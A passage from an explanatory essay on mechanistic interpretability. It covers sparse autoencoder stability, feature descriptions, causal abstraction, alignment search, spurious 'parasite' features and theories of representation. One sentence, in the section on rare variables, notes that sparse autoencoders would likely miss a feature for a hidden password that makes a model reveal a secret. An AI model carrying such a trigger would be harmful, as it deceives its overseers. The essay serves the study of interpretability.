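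The unstable features covered a similar subspace in every SAE, so they weren't just noise, but the individual directions inside it changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs can describe a similar subspace with different directions, just as we can describe the four states by a and b or by a and c.

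However, the features that matter most aren't always stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variation in activations. With three common types of SAE, the 50 most important features were 7 to 53 percentage points less likely to recur than the dictionary as a whole. For a fourth type, trained on GPT-2, an extra penalty on feature activations raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 11% to 98%. The penalty changed the SAE's objective but not GPT-2, so features may be stable only because the objective breaks ties the same way every time.

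Successfully editing a model through a set of features doesn't prove that they are units the model itself uses, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. In one partly random version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another, training could rotate each direction by at most about 37 degrees from its starting value (a cosine similarity of 0.8). The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of making targeted changes to the model through the features, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. The partly random SAEs weren't pure noise, though, because the rest of each one still learned from the data.

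In a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, one popular type of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data. Good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

### What activates a feature and what it does

We can group a variable's values by how they affect later variables, or by how earlier variables affect them. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) illustrates the second way with an election in which 100 people vote on a proposition after a campaign has run some of its advertisements. Among voters whom the advertisements influence equally, we can learn about the advertisements only from the total number of votes. But the individual votes may still affect what happens next, for example if a voter has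 promised a friend to vote in favour.

Most automated descriptions of features are based on causes. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and summarises what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these with descriptions based on effects. They found the effects either by calculating which tokens the feature's direction would promote if it were fed straight into the model's output step, or by amplifying the feature and recording which tokens' scores changed most.

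Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, a language model was given three sets of text, one produced by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying other features, and had to choose the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test. Some gaps were only a few percentage points, while others were as large as 15 to 30. Combining both kinds of description usually worked best.

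The researchers also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. One feature was active in sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so either description alone would be misleading.

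Output descriptions also helped researchers find inputs that activate "dead" features, which are never active on the texts they have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features from SAEs for Gemma-2 and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature would promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. For most of the features they activated, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough.

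Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature a score for its inputs and another for its outputs. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they calculate

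(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value from before the change.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, while output scores were high in roughly the last third. A feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures but may act through later features that the test doesn't examine, so a low output score doesn't mean that a feature has no effect.

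Arad and colleagues used AxBench to test whether output scores help with steering. This benchmark rates whether steered text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
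| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's original figures. The filter raised the score from their own rerun by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features failed the test, but the other methods were still tested on those concepts. Choosing features by their effects helps, but prompting the model still works about twice as well.

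### Three hard cases

A probe can read a variable that no later output depends on, such as the parity of the 0s in the parity machine. States that differ only in such a variable are the same computational state, even if an SAE has a feature for each value. The early-layer copy of the belief state in Qwen3-1.7B may be a similar case, since replacing it didn't have the expected effect. One successful intervention is enough to show that a network uses a variable, but failed interventions are evidence only about the continuations that someone tried.

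In the network that depends on x₁ + x₂, adding 1 to either activation has the same effect on every later output, but a dictionary might still list the two directions as separate features. Something similar may happen in language models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features whose directions are close to that of a probe tend to steer a model about equally well. But steering success is a coarse measure, and two features that steer equally well could still have different effects on other text. They might also respond to different inputs, which would matter to a functionalist who defines states partly by their causes.

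A direction's effect can depend on context. Suppose a later layer multiplies an activation x by a variable z, which is 1 in questions and −1 in statements, and the output depends only on the product. Raising x by 1 raises the output by 1 in a question and lowers it by 1 in a statement. If questions and statements are equally common, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the network doesn't use x. Future-equivalence avoids this mistake because it compares whole states. It also treats x = 1, z = 1 and x = −1, z = −1 as the same state, since both give a product of 1. The computational state is the product, so the direction for x has no single effect to describe.

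*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists five properties that a good set of features needs, including that each feature stands for one concept and that few are active at once. Zhang and Wang add that these properties don't guarantee that a feature has a causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the feature in a particular context.

### Statistics as a way to search

An activation space contains infinitely many directions, and researchers can test only some of them by intervening. An SAE gives them a list of thousands of candidates to test, without requiring them to know in advance what they are looking for. Computing Arad and colleagues' output score takes one run of the model per feature. Filtering by this score with a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and noticeably improved steering with the rest.

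It may be possible to rule out some candidates before running the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely other directions in the dictionary surround a feature's direction partly predicts how much steering the feature needs to produce a given effect. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in absolute value, but the relationship weakened in deep layers.

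For this purpose, a dictionary doesn't have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. If a feature passes a causal test, the result is still valid even if another random seed would have produced a different dictionary.

The strategy works less well for rare variables. In a second test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues varied how often the known features occurred, from about three times in a million to six times in a hundred. The best type of SAE recovered 43% of them and the other three types only 7 to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the more frequent ones. Missing a feature that is active once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, and usually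 little to the average change in output. So if a password makes a model reveal a secret, both standard and end-to-end SAEs are likely to miss the feature that responds to the password.

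## Finding causal variables by intervention

An alternative to testing candidates from a sparse autoencoder is to write down an algorithm that the network might be using and check whether anything inside the network behaves like the algorithm's variables. These variables give a way to divide the state into parts, which future-equivalence does not.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this check in terms of causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on a network have matching effects. Their main example comes from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If we write the objects as binary digits A₁ to A₄, a small circuit solves the task:

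B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("different") otherwise

We can compare the circuit with a small neural network that follows their hand-built example. Write r(z) for a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = r(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = r(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = r(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = r(x₄ − x₃)

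With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the second hidden layer and the output are:

k₁ = r(p − q), k₂ = r(q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q

y = r(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network's answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is positive. We match B₁ with the first two hidden units and B₂ with the other two. Each B is 1 when its two units are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

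In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its internal values with the values they take on another input, the source. We make the matching replacement in the circuit and compare the answers. The table uses (0,0,0,1) as the base and (0,0,1,1) as the source, and replaces the values of h₃ and h₄.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Circuit |
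|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | 1, 0 | different |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | same | 1, 1 | same |
| Base after the swap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | same | 1, 1 | same |

The swap changes both answers to "same". The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and swapping either pair of units passes the test in all of them.

In general, let τ translate the network's values into the circuit's values, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

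τ(the network's values under i) = the circuit's values under ω(i).

The relation is a *constructive* abstraction when each of the circuit's variables has its own group of units, as it does here. This condition is similar to Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region of the system.

The test can rule out an algorithm even if it always gives the right answer. In the binary version of the task, the answer is "same" whenever the number of 1s is even, so an algorithm could also compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then check whether the two results agree. Our network doesn't work this way. Its hidden units are all 0 on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0), so swapping in values from either input has the same effect. In the alternative algorithm the effects should differ, because A₁ = A₃ is true of the first input and false of the second. No assignment of hidden units to that algorithm's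 variables can make it match the network.

### Searching for a rotation

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of the equality task. They reported that no groups of hidden units behaved like B₁ and B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation from examples. For each base and source, it rotates both activation vectors, copies some of the source's coordinates into the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. If the output differs from the answer the circuit gives after the matching swap, gradient descent adjusts the rotation but not the network's weights. Researchers then report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new input pairs for which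 the network's answer matches the circuit's.

Take the earlier example of a network that stores one variable as x₁ + x₂ and another as x₁ − x₂. The base has activations (3, 1) and the source has (5, 1). To take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, we need a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which gives (4, 2). The second activation changes to 2 even though it was 1 in both runs. When we swap a single coordinate, along a direction v of length 1, the new activation vector is

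h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v.

The rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of the simple model. Most researchers use rotations because they assume networks store variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. If a network stored a variable along a curve, as Llama seemed to do with the mean of a list of numbers, a more flexible map might find it when a rotation couldn't.

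### With no limits on the map, every algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that this flexibility can make the test empty. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
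- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The equality task, which has 16 inputs, shows how the proof works. Suppose a network meets the conditions and has a layer of two units. We number the inputs by reading them as binary, so (0,0,0,1) is 1 and (0,0,1,1) is 3. We can then choose an alignment map that sends the activations for input *n* to the point (*n*, *n*). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read B₂, or anything else about the input, from the first coordinate alone.

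If we swap the first coordinate of input 3 into input 1, we get the point (3, 1), which no input produces. The map has to send this point back to some activation vector, but we are still free to choose which one. The circuit outputs "same" for this swap, so we pick an unused activation vector from which the network also outputs "same". We can choose a vector this way for each of the 240 mixed points.

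The rival circuit fits just as well. Swapping input 0 into input 1 gives the point (0, 1), for which the original circuit's answer is "same". If the first coordinate stands for whether A₁ = A₃, the rival's answer is "different", so we send the same point to a different vector. The full proof allows infinitely many inputs, but there are enough real numbers to give each input its own coordinates, and enough activation vectors for each answer. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

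Like Putnam's mapping of a rock, this map performs the computation we wanted to attribute to the system. Whoever builds it must already know the algorithm's answer to every swap and which activations lead to which answers.

The theorem does not apply to our hand-built network because the network's first layer loses information. That layer gives the same hidden values when the first pair is (0,0) as when it is (1,1), which ruled out the rival circuit. Such information loss can rarely rule out rival circuits in language models, because different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

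### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. They used reversible neural networks as the alignment maps for a small network trained on hierarchical equality, the task above with each object written as four numbers. Rotations found the two equality variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

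Their language task, also used by He and colleagues, requires a model to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task.

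The theorem assumes that the network already gives the right answers, but these results are possible because the proof uses this assumption only for runs without a swap between different inputs. When we leave input 1 alone, or swap it with itself, it stays at the point (1, 1). The map sends this point back to the original activations, and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. A swap between different inputs creates a mixed point such as (3, 1), which the map can send to activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. A network can therefore pass every swap between different inputs and still fail the task. The algorithm isn't an abstraction of such a network, because the definition of abstraction also covers runs with no intervention.

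We should therefore compare interchange accuracy with the model's ordinary accuracy. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The score for a rotation rose with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours rotations but say they can't formalise the intuition. In some cases, even the rotation scored higher than the model.

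The experiments also showed limits to what these maps can learn. One hypothesised algorithm for the equality task copied the first object into a variable, and accuracy stayed near 50% with every map tested. The hidden layers contained this information, and further tests suggested that the maps were too small to capture it. On the language task, a map trained with one set of names failed on prompts with different names.

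### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it defeats their account. They hold that an explanation should let us control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. Even a very complicated alignment map meets this standard, because someone who had it could change one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone and get the output the algorithm would give. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

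They describe a second circuit for the equality task that computes D₁, which is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. We can recover the original variables by setting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ = D₂. But to set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ alone, we have to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ so that it is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. The original circuit correctly predicts the result, yet many people would deny that the second circuit works like the original.

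According to Geiger and colleagues, this intuition is about generalisation. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying they compare each pair and then compare the results. We would expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. If they failed, we would conclude that the variable we had found wasn't sameness in general. An explanation can also help us predict what a system will do after further training.

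Huang and colleagues (2025) located causal variables in language models using only linear maps. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, where other prediction methods could fail. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in Turkish lira or Canadian dollars. Models tended to answer correctly when they matched the new input to the variables they already used.

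This lets us reject the maps in the proof, which assign an answer to each swap separately and so make no predictions about inputs their builder hasn't considered. The map that failed on new names is a practical example. But the new inputs have to differ in ways that matter to the proposed algorithm, because the non-linear maps often passed when tested on new pairs of the same kind, even on untrained networks.

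The reply also makes the notion of implementation very weak. If a map itself supplies the answers, some of the control gained by intervening through it comes from the map rather than the system. Kanai and Ma require an intervention to belong to the system's own physical organisation, so they would exclude such interventions. Geiger and colleagues expect that explanations will need limits on the map, but that the right limits will depend on the kind of system and task.

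### Directions that mislead

Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, but it doesn't remove every false positive. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap links two unrelated directions. Suppose one unit is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses that unit. A second unit is always 0 in ordinary use, though a positive value would change the answer. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping along the diagonal between the two units gives (0, 1) by the formula above. The positive value in the second unit changes the answer, so the swap appears to show that the network uses the property.

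Makelov and colleagues objected that such swaps rely on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that swaps of genuine variables can rely on one too. In the earlier network, the output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so changes along (1, −1) have no effect. Suppose the network stores a variable in x₁ alone. Raising x₁ by 1 moves the state by half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so even an intervention on the right unit partly follows the ineffective direction. The reply shows that using such a direction isn't enough to make a variable spurious, but it doesn't give a way to recognise spurious variables.

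*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a wider class of spurious variables, which can occur even when both directions are active in ordinary use. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but sends no signals onwards. This neuron's activation, *g*, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another activation, *n*, controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". Both subjects are singular, so both have *n* = −1.

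Now take *g* and *n* − *g* as the two coordinates, which is a reversible linear change. For "the man", *g* is −1 and *n* − *g* is 0. If we replace *g* with its value for "the woman" and hold *n* − *g* at 0, *n* rises to 1 and the model chooses "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model uses the gender neuron. The effect comes from the alignment map, which makes a change in *g* also change *n*. As in the two-bit network, the result is ambiguous because the effect of changing a variable depends on what we hold fixed.

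A rotation can't stretch one direction relative to another, so it is less likely to produce a misleading feature. Swapping along the diagonal moves "the man" from (−1, −1) only to (0, 0), on the boundary between the two verbs. But if the gender values were −3 and 3, the same swap would move it from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would change. Sutter and colleagues proved that linear maps can create such features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output. They proved the same for rotations under stricter conditions.

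They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they found a direction through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. As with the untrained networks, this hypothesis fits the swaps but not the model's ordinary behaviour, since the model ordinarily chooses a singular verb for "the woman".

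The second case is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and an earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly richer map found one.

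Several tests suggest that this variable is also spurious. When the researchers moved prompts around the plane given by the map, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions lined up. Removing the whole plane from the activations lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is weaker evidence than it may seem, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

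The most convincing test used the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10. The map could make the carry appear to add or subtract any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Since no sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7, for example, the successful swaps aren't good evidence that Llama computes a carry. It may still compute one somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

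Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a parasite feature. The researchers trained a map that made a review's subject, food or entertainment, appear to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, swaps still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Checking the model's ordinary outputs would refute this hypothesis, since a rave review of a meal is still positive, but it wouldn't refute the carry hypothesis, which always gives the right sum.

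### More than one explanation

Causal abstraction may not give a unique explanation, even without spurious variables. As the *Dilemma* paper (Sutter et al.) reports, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

More than one explanation can fit the same network, and sometimes this is harmless. Our hand-built network implements the equality circuit, but it also implements a shorter algorithm that computes only B₁ and then works out the answer in one step. These two descriptions differ in how much detail they give, but they don't conflict. It is more troubling when two explanations divide the same activations into different variables, as could happen with the two-bit network.

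Different training runs can also produce different coordinates, as they do for sparse autoencoders. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask when an intervention keeps its meaning after such a change. They assume that each concept corresponds to a block of coordinates and that we always intervene on complete blocks.

They prove that every abstraction built on the blocks survives if we change coordinates reversibly inside each block and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction. Suppose there are two blocks of one bit each, x₁ and x₂, and we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ while leaving y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. A concept that depended only on x₁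 now depends on both y₁ and y₂.

A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the blocks are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the two concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, where ⊕ is exclusive or. If we replace x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃, the two x₃ terms cancel and the first concept is unchanged. The theorem therefore concerns what we can guarantee for every concept that could be built on the blocks.

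This makes it safer to intervene on complete blocks than on single coordinates. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders, and the effects stayed approximately the same. But the theorem takes the blocks as given. If an alignment search had wrongly put the gender neuron and the verb activation in the same block, reversible changes inside that block would preserve the mistake.

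### Activations the network never produces

An interchange intervention uses values from real runs, but it can combine them in a way that no real run does. Our hand-built network avoids this problem because its first two hidden units depend only on the first pair of inputs and the other two only on the second pair, so any values the first two produce can occur with any values the other two produce. After the swap in the table, for instance, the hidden units have the same values as when the input is (0,0,1,1).

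If we set h₃ and h₄ to 1 by hand, the abstraction fails. The units are equal, so B₂ is 1 by our rule. If the first pair also matches, the circuit outputs "same". But the network has p = 0 and q = 2, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and it outputs "different". No input makes both units positive, because x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ can't both be greater than 0. Geiger and colleagues let the map from units to variables leave such cases undefined, so they don't count against the circuit.

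For a transformer, we can't forbid unnatural activations, because swaps, like steering, almost always produce them. Grant and others (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of departure from natural activations, as Sutter and colleagues explain in *Parasite Features*. Harmless departures move activations only in directions that later layers ignore, while pernicious ones switch on pathways that the original inputs wouldn't have used.

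The maps in the triviality proof depend entirely on unnatural activations. Each map is reversible and already pairs every natural activation vector with its own input, so it must send each mixed point to a vector that no input produces. If we accepted only swaps that ended at natural activations, this construction would fail, but in a real transformer we would also lose nearly every useful experiment.

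Parasite features can satisfy even this restriction. In the gender neuron example, the swap takes "the man" to *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, the state that "the women" would normally produce, so the later layers process it normally. But the swap makes a difference in gender alone cause a difference in number, which never happens in the ordinary network. We therefore have to check how the new activations were chosen as well as whether they look normal.

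How much this matters depends on what we want to explain. How the later layers respond to an activation vector is a fact about the network, even if no prompt produces that vector. But if we want to know how the network behaves on ordinary text, an intervention result that depends on unnatural activations is only weak evidence for or against a proposed algorithm.

### Starting from an algorithm or from the dynamics

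Causal abstraction and future-equivalence both classify internal conditions by their later effects, but only causal abstraction requires us to propose an algorithm in advance. We can apply future-equivalence to the first hidden layer of the hand-built network, where the 16 inputs produce nine different sets of hidden values. If the network's answer is the only readout and we allow no interventions, these nine merge into two states, one for each answer. The two states don't preserve the values of B₁ and B₂, because the answer is the same when both pairs match as when neither does. If we also allow an intervention that sets h₃ and h₄ to 0, the resulting states do preserve those values.

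| B₁, B₂ | Answer with no intervention | Answer after setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | same | same |
| 0, 0 | same | different |
| 1, 0 | different | same |
| 0, 1 | different | different |

We now have four states, one for each combination of the circuit's variables, and we found them without referring to the circuit. We did have to treat h₃ and h₄ as a group and change them together. An alignment search looks for such groups, so it can supply the interventions that future-equivalence requires.

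The gender neuron example shows why we can't accept every group that a search returns. If we can only set *g* and *n* separately, two states that differ only in *g* have the same future, so the quotient merges them. If we also allow the spurious swap, the quotient separates them, because the amount the swap adds to *n* depends on the old value of *g*. The swap therefore creates the difference it seems to detect. In a real language model, the two states would be separate even without the swap, since the subject's gender affects later words such as "he" and "she".

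Researchers can also let the network's behaviour correct the algorithm. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃,

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ is true half of the time. They began with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer o₅. An alignment search found a place in the middle of the network where swaps matched this hypothesis about 78% of the time.

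They then linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers, and looked for large groups in which nearly all the inputs were linked to each other. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a place that stores only o₃ can look as if it stores the answer. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent, about 81% of random swaps at such a place should give the predicted answer, which is close to what they found. They added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a new variable, repeated the search and eventually recovered the whole formula.

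This resembles the splitting procedure for finding a quotient. However, links between inputs don't always divide them into separate classes, just as being "close enough" doesn't always do so for states, so the researchers accept a group if 98% of its pairs are linked.

The usual test of an alignment also covers less of the future than future-equivalence does, because it normally checks one answer rather than every allowed continuation. A swap might give the right next word and still disrupt the rest of the paragraph. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, add that even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because the parts of the network matched to the algorithm's intermediate variables may not affect one another as those variables do in the algorithm.

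Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten simulated systems. Researchers broadly agree on how these systems work, so the team could pair each correct explanation with deliberately broken ones. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished correct explanations from broken ones, and only if the researchers also changed the parts of the system that the explanation left out. Otherwise, an explanation could omit a part that affects the result and still pass, as long as that part kept its usual value. The team's own score, which includes this check, identified the broken explanations in all ten systems, sometimes after as few as 30 interventions.

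## Whether causal role fixes what a state represents

Showing by intervention that later layers of a network depend on a variable doesn't establish what the variable represents. We can use future-equivalence to identify which states a system has, but not what they are about. Shai asked, for example, where "cat" comes from when a person thinks of a cat with their eyes closed.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a direction in activation space could get its content from its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. A definition based only on later effects leaves out some of these relations.

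### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and worked out how to test them in language models:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about a property of the input.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
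- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Future-equivalence comes closest to the use condition. If two states have different futures, something later in the system depends on the difference. But future-equivalence counts every effect, while the use condition requires an effect that fits the property and the task. Harding would remove the information about the property, leave information about other properties alone, and check whether performance gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If the model was using the subject's number, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also change the model's future, but it would not be evidence that the model used number.

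The information condition concerns a state's past. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains it as the idea that representations are causal results of features in the input. A quotient shows which inputs lead to which states, but information also depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose a network enters a certain state for every picture of a cat or a fox and for nothing else. If half the pictures show cats and half show refrigerators, the state carries one bit of information about whether there is a cat. If half show cats and half show foxes, the network is always in that state, so the state carries no information about whether there is a cat. The network and all its possible futures are the same in both cases.

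The definition can't meet the misrepresentation condition by itself. When Shai's cat classifier gives 0.95 for a wooden table, we can work out which state it was in and what that state leads to. But we can't conclude from comparing futures that the output is a mistake unless we already know that the state was supposed to indicate cats.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition that a state must be able to misrepresent, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to say why a state means "cat" rather than "anything that puts the network in this state".

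Researchers often use "representation" loosely. According to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), some apply the word to any state that carries information, others require the information to be in a form the system could use, and others require the system to actually use it. In the loosest sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

### The same pattern with and without a cat

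The cat classifier passes a picture through one layer after another, so the activations of a single layer are its whole state at that depth. Suppose a researcher shows it a picture of a cat and records the activations of one layer, then shows it a refrigerator and overwrites the same layer with the recorded activations. From that layer on, the two runs are identical, and both output 0.98. The computational state at that layer is therefore the same in both runs, although the picture of the cat produced it in the first and the researcher produced it in the second.

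If a state were about whatever caused it on each occasion, the second state would be about the researcher's intervention. Error would also be impossible, because every state would correctly represent its own cause. Most theories avoid this by assigning content to a *kind* of state rather than to each occurrence. The state then means "cat" in both runs and is wrong in the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes a representation's content from its target, the thing it is applied to on a particular occasion. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat, the content is "cat" and the target is the paper. In our second run, the target is the refrigerator.

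The computational state doesn't determine whether a representation is accurate, since the same state can be accurate in one run and inaccurate in another. It might still determine what the state represents. Our example can't settle this, because both runs use the same network with the same training history. We would have to compare systems that have the same futures but different histories or surroundings.

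### Causes, functions and roles

The simplest theory is that a kind of state represents whatever usually causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that this isn't enough, because of what he called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that a horse in poor light might trigger the same brain state as a dog. If causes alone fix the content, the state could mean "dog or horse in poor light", and then it wouldn't be in error when the horse triggers it. Causes also come in chains, so the theory has to say why the state is about the dog and not about the light the dog reflects.

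Teleological theories try to solve this by appealing to functions, which usually come from past selection. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to do so. Likewise, a brain state could have the function of indicating dogs even when a horse triggers it. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that this function could come from learning as well as evolution.

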